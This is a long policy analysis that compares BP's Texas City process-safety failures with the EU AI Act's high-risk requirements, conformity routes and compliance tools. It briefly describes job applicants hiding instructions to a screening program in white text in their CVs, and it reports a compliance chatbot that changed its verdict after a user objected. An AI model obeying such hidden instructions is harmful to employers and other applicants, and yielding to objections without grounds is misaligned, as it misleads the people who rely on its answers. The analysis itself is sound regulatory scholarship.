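The Baker Panel recommended that BP measure process safety separately, using leading and lagging indicators. A leading indicator tracks whether safeguards are in working order, for example by counting overdue inspections. A lagging indicator counts failures, such as leaks. The panel also called for better audits and asked BP's directors to hire an independent monitor to report to them annually on progress for at least five years.

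BP began tracking several process-safety measures at corporate level, including overdue inspections and uncontrolled releases, and later appointed several directors to oversee process safety. The wider industry gained a standard for process-safety indicators in 2010, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025). Two of the standard's four tiers are suitable for nationwide public reporting, and the other two are for use inside individual plants.

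By 2025 the agency had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from the investigation. In the remaining one, it asks OSHA to require companies to review how budget cuts, staff changes and reorganisations might affect process safety. A closed recommendation means that the recipient took steps the agency accepted, but it isn't evidence that explosions became rarer. The same publication mentions a later fatal fire at the Toledo refinery and describes vessel overflow as a recurring failure.

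Separate indicators can also mislead. Cherry Point reported almost no overdue inspections between 2000 and 2006, yet the Baker Panel's consultants found overdue inspections of several vessels and many pipes. Reports of near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't, also varied widely between refineries. Cherry Point recorded about 1,770 for every major incident, while Carson, in California, recorded 36. The panel doubted that Cherry Point really had so many more, and suspected that staff elsewhere were failing to notice or report them. Bonuses for low counts could make such underreporting worse.

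### How far the comparison with AI extends

BP used the injury rate to measure its performance, whereas the AI Act groups properties as legal requirements. The law already treated process safety separately at Texas City, so the case is weak evidence that legal grouping causes neglect. It is stronger evidence that managers and regulators can neglect a danger when they rely on something easier to measure. The Baker Panel attributed BP's focus on injuries partly to the law, because OSHA required companies to report them, and partly to competitors comparing themselves on the same figures.

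Using the word "safety" for both injury prevention and explosion prevention probably made the mistake easier, though neither inquiry tested this. An injury rate does measure a kind of safety, so an executive could readily take it as evidence about explosions. People are less likely to mistake a fairness score for evidence about catastrophic failure. A single certificate covering both fairness and catastrophic failure might make that mistake more likely, especially among customers or directors who never see the separate results.

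Engineers have long known how refineries explode, so they know that leaks and faulty alarms deserve attention. Texas City had ample warning of this kind. The same drum had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and in more than three-quarters of startups over the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range its instrument could measure. Nobody has comparable experience of catastrophic AI failures, so it is harder for AI developers to know which small failures to count. BP had no evidence that its injury rate rose and fell with the risk of catastrophe, and a developer that tracks, say, how often a model disobeys instructions in tests would need such evidence for its own figure.

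## From the "trustworthy AI" guidelines to the AI Act's high-risk requirements

BP largely chose which safety figures its managers saw. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will have less choice, because the AI Act lists the properties they must demonstrate. The list grew out of ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed. The group set seven requirements for trustworthy AI and gave them equal importance: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

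The experts gave fairness its own heading but put security and resistance to attack under technical robustness and safety, along with accuracy and backup plans for when a system fails.

In 2020 the group turned the seven requirements into a questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which developers use to assess their own systems. One question is whether they considered attacks that corrupt the training data. Using ALTAI is voluntary, and developers don't have to show their answers to anyone outside the company. A "yes" documents that someone considered these attacks, but the system may still be vulnerable to them.

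### The claim that ALTAI misses 69% of known vulnerabilities

The review *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability* (2025) reports that ALTAI overlooks 69% of known AI security vulnerabilities. It cites *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) for this claim, but that paper reports a different finding.

Five researchers read three documents line by line: ALTAI, a data-protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, and the playbook for the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They logged a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security, for instance by exposing sensitive data. They rated how likely each problem was, from 1 to 5, and how severe, from 1 to 4, and combined the two ratings into a risk level. They found 28 concerns in ALTAI, 30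 in the UK toolkit and 78 in the NIST playbook, and mostly agreed on what counted as a concern. Four industry experts reviewed some of the concerns, mainly the most serious, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three experts accepted.

The percentage is the share of a document's concerns that the team rated high or extremely high risk. It is 69.23% for the NIST playbook and 75% for ALTAI, so the review took its figure from the wrong document. Neither percentage measures known vulnerabilities, because nobody compared ALTAI with a catalogue of attacks. A questionnaire whose only flaw was serious would score 100%.

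Even those percentages don't match the counts that Madhavan and colleagues publish. They report 17 high-risk concerns among ALTAI's 28 (61%) and 49 among NIST's 78 (63%).

They also rank ALTAI as the most exposed to attack, with a score of 0.51 against about 0.3 for the other two. They calculate the score by multiplying each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk and adding up the results. The score mostly measures how much the concerns cluster around one cause, so a document with a single trivial concern would get the maximum of 1. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns come from vaguely defined processes.

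Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that their risk ratings are subjective, that four is a small number of experts, and that they may have missed some concerns. It is also unclear whether they were always measuring security. Their examples of what can go wrong under ALTAI include two fairness failures that involved no attacker: the algorithm that predicted British students' grades in 2020 and an Amazon recruiting tool that undervalued women.

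Madhavan and colleagues find that ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" data protection without defining it, so two companies could give the same answer after doing very different amounts of work. They don't blame ALTAI for this, since its purpose was to promote trustworthy AI in general, but they worry that organisations use it as a security guide.

### What Articles 8 to 14 require

The AI Act makes much of this list binding for high-risk systems. Under Article 8, providers must meet all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, taking into account the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act is in force, but these articles won't bind providers until December 2027 at the earliest, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

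Articles 9 to 15 also number seven, but they don't match the seven requirements of 2019. Environmental well-being is gone, and cybersecurity has gained a heading. Fairness no longer has its own heading and is spread across the rules on data, on risks to fundamental rights and on accuracy for particular groups.

Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to requiring catastrophic-failure assurance. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are in normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add safeguards against the ones design can't remove, and provide users with information and training. The provider must repeat this process throughout the system's life.

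The Act requires that the remaining, or residual, risk be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. It doesn't quantify "acceptable" or specify who judges, so the provider judges first. Before sale, the provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider itself has defined in advance.

Older safety rules could help make "acceptable" more specific. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets Article 9 through the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a provider must keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This would at least force the provider to explain why it stopped there. But the Act's phrase "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost, so a court might demand more. Teichmann also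 notes that the Act sets no numerical limit for harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

A provider that takes Article 9 seriously would produce a risk management file that is close to a safety case. A less serious provider could fill its file by listing a few obvious hazards, adding a paragraph on each and calling the rest acceptable.

Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must look for biases that could endanger people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take appropriate measures against them. The article sets no limit on the size of gaps between groups, so an auditor can recompute a hiring tool's selection rates but won't find a figure in the Act to compare them with.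 If fairness turns out to be easier to audit than security or safety, which have no pass mark in the Act either, that will be because selection rates are easy to measure.

Articles 11 to 14 rely more on documentary evidence:

- **Article 11** requires a technical file before sale. Among other things, it must describe the test procedures and metrics and include dated, signed test reports.
- **Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace what happened and spot emerging risks.
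- **Article 13** requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, resist the temptation to over-rely on it, overrule it and stop it.

The Act lists what the technical file and the instructions must contain, so an auditor can check them item by item. It has no such list for human oversight, which need only be "commensurate" with the risks. One of the few numerical requirements in these articles is that, in most cases, two people must separately confirm a match made by a system that identifies people at a distance, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. An auditor can also easily see that a system has a stop button, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a tired operator would press it in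 time.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces these three terms back to the expert group's 2019 guidelines. Those guidelines treated resistance to attack as part of robustness, as did the Commission's 2020 policy paper. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, moved it to cybersecurity. The final Act covers both properties in one article but keeps them separate. Robustness means withstanding unintentional errors and faults, while cybersecurity means withstanding deliberate attempts to alter how a system behaves.

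The separation is incomplete. The Cybersecurity Act, an older EU law, defines "cybersecurity" to cover accidental threats as well as deliberate ones, and a certificate under it can count as proof of cybersecurity under Article 15. Nolte and colleagues warn that the two definitions may cause confusion.

The required levels of resilience also differ. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but against attackers it need only be resilient, with measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for robustness is slightly stricter, probably because a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over what attackers try. The stricter wording favors safety on paper, but neither standard gives testers a numerical target. "As resilient as possible" depends on the state of the art and on the system's other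 requirements, and Article 9 still allows some residual risk.

Providers also choose how to measure accuracy, and their choice can hide a dangerous weakness. Researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on clean data with its accuracy on disturbed data. Suppose a program monitors an electricity grid for 10,000 hours, 100 of which contain a dangerous fault. With clean sensor readings, it catches 95 of the faults and raises no false alarms, so it is right in 99.95% of hours. With noisy readings, it catches only 50 and still raises no false alarms, so it is right in 99.5% of hours. The program looks robust because its overall accuracy drops by less than half a percentage point, even though the share of faults it catches falls from 95% to 50%. Nolte and colleagues want technical standards to include guidance on choosing a measure.

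Nolte and colleagues raise two further problems that matter for rare failures. First, Article 15 requires performance to be "consistent" but does not specify how much variation is acceptable. Second, the Act applies to whole systems, while researchers mostly test models, which are only one component. They argue that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. Combining them is hard because components can fail together, like the nurse's check and the alarm in the triage example.

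In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission accepted that companies would have to make sure their products work even without the rules, and justified the accuracy and robustness rules as a way to make substandard companies improve. That reasoning is sound for everyday accuracy, which customers notice, but weaker for a failure that happens once in thirty years, because a careless company can sell its product for a long time before anyone finds out.

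### A hiring tool and a grid controller

The same articles apply to very different systems. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. A program that controls part of an electricity grid is high-risk only if it is a safety component of the supply. Under the definition that the European Union adopted in 2026, software that only improves efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The rules therefore probably don't cover a program that forecasts demand so that a utility can buy power cheaply, but they probably do cover one that opens and closes circuit breakers, even if its maker sells it as an efficiency tool.

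Here is the kind of evidence each provider might need:

| Requirement | Hiring tool | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | An analysis of how the tool could wrongly exclude people, and a case for accepting the errors that remain | A hazard analysis of how faults could cut power or injure workers, including several safeguards failing at once |
| Data (Article 10) | Past applications that resemble future ones, and a comparison of results by sex, age and other characteristics | Sensor records that include storms, equipment faults and unusual demand, or simulations of them |
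| Logs and instructions (Articles 12 and 13) | A record of each ranking, and accuracy figures for different groups | A record of each command, and a list of conditions in which the controller is unreliable |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Trials showing that recruiters notice and overrule bad rankings | Drills showing that operators can take over in time |
| Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Tests with oddly formatted CVs, and with CVs that contain hidden instructions to the program | Tests with broken sensors, a working backup, and attempts by hired experts to break in |

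The data rules matter most for the hiring tool, and ordinary statistics can provide much of the evidence. About 3,100 records are enough to detect a gap of five percentage points, as with the triage program.

For the grid controller, risk management and robustness matter most. Suppose it issues a command every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, and the provider wants to show that fewer than one in a million is dangerous. By the rule of three, that takes 3 million commands without a dangerous one, or almost 29 years of operation. A simulator could run through them much faster, but the provider would have to argue that its model of the grid includes the conditions that cause blackouts, and an auditor would have to be able to judge that argument.

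Each system also has the other's problem to a lesser degree. If the controller has to cut power to some districts to keep the rest supplied, it could repeatedly cut off the same poor neighbourhoods, which would be unfair and possibly dangerous. The hiring tool could recommend an unqualified applicant for a job on which other people's lives depend. But these are secondary issues for most providers of such systems.

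This limits how far fairness checks could crowd out safety testing, since a hiring tool poses little catastrophic risk and a grid controller needs few fairness checks. If the maker of a grid controller neglects rare failures, it is more likely to be because of the work of preparing its technical file, logs and instructions. The worry that bias audits will displace safety testing applies best to systems that can be both unfair and deadly, such as emergency triage, which is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It could also apply to an authority that oversees all three systems and has to decide which kinds of expert to hire.

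### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

The best-known charge of conflation against the AI Act concerns trustworthiness and acceptable risk rather than fairness, security and safety. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU's idea of trust is too simple and that the EU is overselling what the Act can do.

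The hiring tool illustrates the difference. Its provider might judge, after careful testing, that wrongly rejecting one good applicant in fifty is an acceptable residual risk. The rejected applicant took no part in that judgment and may have good reasons not to trust the tool, the employer or the regulator. Laux and colleagues doubt that the EU can engineer citizens' trust through rules like these. They warn that people's trust in AI may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

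This criticism would apply equally to a law that covered only safety, and it doesn't show that the Act confuses fairness with safety or that companies will test the wrong things. It does make the word "acceptable" in Article 9 look more important, because people who trust a system because it has a certificate are relying on a judgment about residual risk that the provider may have made alone. If the risk is a rare disaster, they probably won't find out that the judgment was wrong until the disaster happens.

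### The case for grouping the requirements

The strongest point in favour of a single set of requirements is that a provider must meet all of them, so an excellent fairness result can't make up for a dangerous fault. A scheme that added up points could allow that. Texas City's bonus plan, which combined cost targets with safety, worked roughly this way, but the AI Act has no total score. EU lawmakers also knew that they were grouping different things. The 2026 amendment lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack as separate risks that the requirements address.

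Separate pass marks would also stop a provider from dropping the hard task, but only if an auditor can recognise careful work on rare failures. If the auditor can only check that a document has the right title, the provider can meet every requirement and still do very little. Cumulative requirements therefore work well against offsetting but only partly prevent effort displacement.

The Act also leaves some room for trade-offs. Article 9 requires providers to consider how the requirements affect one another and to find an "appropriate balance" in meeting them. A provider can't skip robustness, but it may accept somewhat less of it where more would reduce accuracy. Without a fixed minimum, it is hard to distinguish this balancing from using strength in one requirement to offset a shortfall in another.

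That clause makes engineering sense, though, because fixing one fault can create another. Suppose a hiring company learns that applicants are hiding instructions in their CVs, in white text that only its screening program reads. A filter that rejects any CV with unusual formatting would stop the attack, but it may also reject blind applicants whose software produces unusual files. A team responsible for both security and fairness is more likely to notice this than two teams working under separate laws.

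Article 15 itself contains an interaction between fairness and robustness. Some systems keep learning after they are sold, and their outputs can influence the data they later learn from. A hiring tool that learns from who succeeds in a job will never learn about the people it rejected, so an early bias can grow. The Act puts its rule on these feedback loops under robustness, although Nolte and colleagues point out that fairness researchers have done much of the work on biased outputs. They add that researchers still disagree about whether making a model more robust makes it less fair. Until they settle this, there is a decent argument for testing both properties on the same version of a system.

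The remaining argument for merging the requirements is that it lowers compliance costs. A system's description, its logs and many of its test records can support several requirements, and under separate laws a company might have to present them several times. The Act also lets makers of products such as medical devices fold its risk management into the procedures that other EU laws already require. Spending less on paperwork could free time for testing, the opposite of displacement, but companies don't have to use the savings that way.

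### What changed in 2026, and when the requirements apply

The EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026. It delayed the Act's requirements for listed high-risk uses, including hiring tools and grid controllers, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it delayed the requirements from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities.

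The amendment barely changed the requirements themselves, altering only two of Articles 8 to 15. Article 11 already let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical file, and the amendment extended this option to some slightly larger ones. Article 10 had a rule on using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias. Lawmakers extended this rule and moved it to a new Article 4a. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and complains that the EU only bought itself time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could describe the changes the same way.

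Article 4a extends the permission to use certain data for bias testing, which previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI. The data must be necessary for the purpose, and the permission applies only if no other data would be sufficient. Nobody may pass the data on, and its holder must delete it after correcting the bias. The article does not require the newly covered organisations to test for bias.

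The amendment helps safety testing as well as fairness testing. It lets makers of medical devices and certain other products test high-risk AI in real-world conditions before sale, which previously only providers of the listed uses could do. Such trials may reveal hazards that nobody anticipated in the laboratory.

The amendment loosens the grouping in a few places. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. It is still undecided how much of the rule on bias those requirements will include. The amendment also restates an existing rule that a system can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement if it meets the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products. For such a system, the evidence on security may come from a different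 statute than the evidence on fairness and robustness.

Because of the delay, nobody can yet observe how Articles 8 to 15 affect testing. But researchers could record now how much skilled staff time providers spend on rare failures, and measure it again after December 2027. For the following eight months, the requirements will bind providers of the listed uses but not makers of medical devices, who could serve as a comparison group. The comparison would be imperfect, because device makers must already follow safety laws and many companies will prepare early.

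Researchers would also have to allow for a grace period. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A grid controller that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Articles 8 to 15 for years. This gives its maker a reason to launch early and to avoid significant design changes afterwards, even ones that would make the controller safer.

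## How conformity with the AI Act is assessed

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider will have to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 sets out three routes, which differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company examines the evidence.

### Three routes

For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own system. This procedure, called internal control, applies to points 2 to 8 of the list, according to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers. Those points cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The hiring tool and the grid controller are both assessed this way.

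Point 1 covers biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or the substitute rules that the Commission can adopt where standards are missing. Applying only part of a standard isn't enough, according to the wording of Article 43 that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Otherwise providers need an outside assessor, called a notified body. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Because the standards are late, a company selling face recognition would need an outside assessor if the rules applied today, but once standards exist it could choose internal control by applying them in full.

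The third route is for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The provider follows the product's existing procedure and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the rules for this route but left the other two, and the annexes that describe them, unchanged. Under the new text, putting high-risk AI in a product doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. Manufacturers who can assess themselves under the product law because they follow standards can still do so, provided they also follow standards covering all the AI requirements.

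The amendment also specifies that the product procedure applies when a system falls under both a product law and the list of high-risk uses. For example, if the triage program counts as a medical device, it goes through the medical-device procedure, which involves a notified body for riskier devices. Otherwise, its maker can assess it alone.

### What a provider examines under internal control

Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider carries out three checks. The maker of the grid controller would first verify that its quality management system meets Article 17. This system is the company's set of written procedures for designing and testing products, managing data, reporting incidents and assigning responsibility. The maker would then examine the technical file to assess whether the controller meets the essential requirements. Finally, it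 would verify that the controller's development process and the plan for monitoring it after sale match the file.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, keeps it available to the authorities for ten years and applies the CE mark. It also registers the system, in an EU database for most listed systems or in a national register for infrastructure systems.

The annex doesn't mention testing, which is covered only through the requirements in Articles 9 and 11. During the assessment, the maker of the grid controller reads its own test reports and has no duty to repeat a test or try a new one. If its simulations left out ice storms, a colleague doing the assessment could complete all three checks without noticing. A conscientious one might ask about ice storms when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the procedure doesn't require that question.

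A substantial modification after sale requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not. For exceptional reasons, such as protecting key infrastructure, the authorities can allow a system onto the market before its assessment is finished. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) covers this derogation.

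### What a notified body can demand

A notified body also starts with the quality management system and the technical file, but the European Commission's *Annex VII* gives it full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data where relevant to its work. It can require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, and after giving reasons, it can get access to the trained model and its parameters.

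After its assessment, a notified body issues or refuses a certificate. It then periodically audits the provider's quality management system. Notified bodies can demand data and tests, including when they assess AI in a regulated product.

These powers address the main weakness of internal control, because an outside engineer who asks about ice storms can insist on a simulation. Recognising good work on rare failures is still difficult, however. In most cases the provider also chooses and pays the notified body, so a body that demands many extra tests may lose customers to a more lenient one.

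### Why a grid controller needs no outside assessor

A company can therefore certify its own software for switching circuit breakers across a region, while a company that sells emotion recognition may need an outside assessor. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment to biometrics at first because professional certifiers have experience mainly with product safety, and the listed uses pose different kinds of risk. That reason is weaker for infrastructure than for hiring, since a grid failure is much closer to the hazards that product certifiers know.

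The Commission can extend outside assessment to any of the other listed uses without a new law. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The 2026 amendment kept this power.

Critical-infrastructure systems are also exempt from the fundamental-rights impact assessment in Article 27. Before using most listed systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must describe in this assessment who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The European Parliament and Council amended only the article's fourth and fifth paragraphs, leaving the exemption in the first unchanged. One of the amendments requires the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, to provide a questionnaire that users can complete partly by referring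 to their data-protection assessments.

This exemption probably matters less for assurance against catastrophic failure than the lack of an outside assessor. The system's user writes the impact assessment, which requires no tests of the system. Sparing a grid operator this work may leave it more time for safety. The operator does lose one occasion to write down who a blackout would harm, but it already has strong reasons to plan for blackouts, and many operators must also follow separate EU laws on the security and resilience of essential services.

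The choice of route doesn't consistently favour fairness over safety. Notified bodies will examine some face-recognition systems, where bias is a major concern, but also medical devices and lifts, where physical safety is. Hiring tools and infrastructure systems get no outside assessment, so the law relies on the provider's own judgment before sale. Infrastructure is the most important gap here because a rare failure could do very large harm.

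### Capacity and cost

The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so nobody can observe their effect on testing budgets. For now, the evidence concerns preparations.

Those preparations are behind schedule, which was one reason for the delay. The amendment by the European Parliament and Council doesn't say how many notified bodies have been designated so far, but it temporarily lets bodies that already assess products under other EU laws assess the AI in them, if their existing designation included certain checks of their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendment's entry into force. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives that date as 27 July 2026, so the deadline is late January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin.

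A new annex lists the codes that describce what each body is competent to assess. The codes refer to products, kinds of biometric system, or technologies such as software that processes images or text. One covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. None refers to fairness, security or safety. A country therefore can't use these codes to designate one body for bias and another for dangerous failure, and a body with a code for image-processing systems must be able to assess all the requirements for them. It may subcontract some of the work, but grouping the requirements could still affect who does the testing. A body that hires mostly statisticians might be good at checking error rates and poor at judging hazard analyses, and this would not be clear from its code.

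*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites one estimate that complying with the Act could account for up to 17% of a system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates come from other researchers, and neither is official. As cited, they don't separate the costs of bias testing, safety testing and paperwork, a breakdown needed to detect displacement.

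Marino and Lane expect the cost and pace of manual compliance to become unmanageable, because many systems change faster than people can reassess them. They propose software that continually checks a system against the law and fixes the problems it finds. Cheap automatic checks could leave engineers more time to look for rare failures. They could also widen the cost gap between automatic and expert checks, giving providers more reason to run only the automatic ones.

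### Sixty-six ways to verify a system

The framework in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, December 2025) gives a more detailed idea of what an assessment might contain. It sorts the Act's duties under eleven headings: the seven 2019 requirements for trustworthy AI, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It breaks the eleven into 48 smaller requirements and matches them with 66 verification activities, drawing on standards, an auditors' manual and research papers.

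They labelled each activity as a control or a test. Controls are processes and documents, which they say establish accountability, while tests provide empirical evidence of how a system behaves. Adding up the labels gives 53 controls and 13 tests:

| Heading | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
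| Fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Social and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |

Robustness and safety has more than twice as many tests as fairness, though one might expect fairness to have the most if grouping pushed testing toward it. The imbalance between tests and controls is larger, as controls make up 80% of the list. These counts support the worry about documents more than the worry about bias audits.

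The count is a limited measure of effort because it gives equal weight to attacking a system to find its weaknesses, which can take a team weeks, and confirming that a quality policy exists, which takes minutes. The label "test" is also applied loosely. None of the 13 tests is for human oversight. One is a check that data is encrypted, another consists of compiling performance evidence, and several require the assessor to find out whether somebody has tested the system, which an assessor could do by reading a report.

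The framework includes little about rare, severe failures. Eight of its nine risk-management activities are controls, and some of those concern whether the system counts as high-risk. Buscemi and colleagues wanted a framework for every sector, so they left out industry-specific and functional-safety standards, the rules engineers use to keep machinery, cars and medical devices from failing dangerously. A provider that used only this framework would miss much of what engineers in those industries know about preventing disasters.

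Buscemi and colleagues tried the framework on a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The team had tested early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with manipulated messages. Their table lists 43 activities, but many are instructions for later work, such as monitoring for changes in network traffic. The table omits one of the framework's robustness tests, which involves deliberately causing faults in realistic conditions to see whether the system recovers.

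The fairness entries describe security work. Under the check for gaps in the data, the team reported that it had balanced the types of attack so that the system would detect all of them well. Under the involvement of affected communities, it reported that security experts and engineers had reviewed the design. Both steps are sensible, but a vehicle network has no groups of people, such as men and women, to compare for fairness. In this case, the team used the fairness heading to report more security work, or at least to describe the same work again. The case study doesn't report how many hours went to each property, so we can't tell whether work on one took time away from another.

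### What online compliance checkers cover

Many small companies will first encounter the Act through a free website where they answer questions about their system and are told which rules apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 such tools and studied 12, chosen because they were popular, open to the public and based on the final text of the Act. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots and two analysed documents or test results. One questionnaire had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

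Two researchers recorded which of 18 articles of the AI Act each of 12 tools covered. Ten tools covered the articles on banned practices and on whether a system is high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, and three covered the fundamental-rights impact assessment. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered any of Articles 9 to 15.

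Tao and colleagues suggest that the tools don't cover the parts of compliance that depend on evidence. A few questions can establish that a program ranks job applicants, but showing that it ranks them well requires evidence.

There is little sign that the tools give fairness priority over safety. Five covered the article on data, which contains the rules on bias, and four covered Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The difference comes from one questionnaire, which covered only Articles 9 to 14. When tools skip both bias and robustness, that is stronger evidence that people favour questions that are easy to ask than that grouping the two requirements caused the neglect.

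Tao and colleagues also ran six imaginary systems through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". Some caution is reasonable in legal advice, but the reports often didn't identify the missing fact that would settle the question. Most sentences with words such as "must" stated a duty without giving a step to take. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as banned when the chatbot ran on an older language model, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on a newer one. In another exchange, a chatbot changed its verdict after the user objected.

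Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools may create a false sense of compliance. But a tool advertised only as classifying systems may not need to do more, and no checker's report is a conformity assessment. The only high-risk system among the six was a program for screening CVs, so the reports give little evidence of how the tools handle a product that could kill people.

### The case against checklists, and the replies

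Critics of the Act's procedure fear checklist compliance, in which a company meets a rule by showing that it took the listed steps, whether or not they reduced the risk. Levy and Perl argue that process documents contain no testable claims about how a system behaves. For example, a company can truthfully report that its risk committee meets every month even if its product is dangerous, whereas somebody can check a claim that the product fails less than once in a million uses. They add, citing the legal scholar Martin Ebers, that providers largely certify themselves.

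One argument for requiring documents is that they make companies answerable. Someone signs the declaration on the provider's behalf, and a risk file can later show that the company knew about a hazard and accepted it. Investigators of the Texas City explosion relied heavily on BP's own audits and warnings. The prospect of such an inquiry may make managers more careful, but it can also discourage them from recording hazards.

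Process controls can also prevent failures directly. A rule that the hospital laboratory must tell the triage program's maker before changing its units would have prevented the error that sent dying patients to the back of the queue. DO-178, the aviation software standard that Levy and Perl admire for its safety record, is largely a set of process rules. Texas City had many of the right documents too, but staff ticked off steps that nobody had completed. Process rules seem to work when somebody competent checks that people follow them, and under internal control, the provider does this checking.

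The third reply is that authorities can demand more than documents after a system goes on sale. Market surveillance authorities can ask for training data and, under stricter conditions, source code, and they can test products. If documents aren't enough to tell whether a system has violated fundamental rights, a body that protects those rights, such as an equality authority, can ask for a technical test. The Act gives safety agencies no such right, but market surveillance authorities can test for safety on their own initiative.

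The 2026 amendment strengthened this backstop for some systems. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, order a company to give it access to a system, and appoint outside experts. It can also penalize a company that refuses an inspection it has ordered, by up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. The exceptions include critical infrastructure systems built on a company's own model, so national authorities will usually supervise grid controllers.

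Market surveillance is best at catching faults that produce complaints. An equality authority may hear from hundreds of rejected applicants, but a controller that will fail once in thirty years gives authorities no reason to investigate before then. To prevent rare disasters, an authority would have to choose which systems to test based on how much harm they could do, before anything seems wrong.

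### Certifying a failure rate

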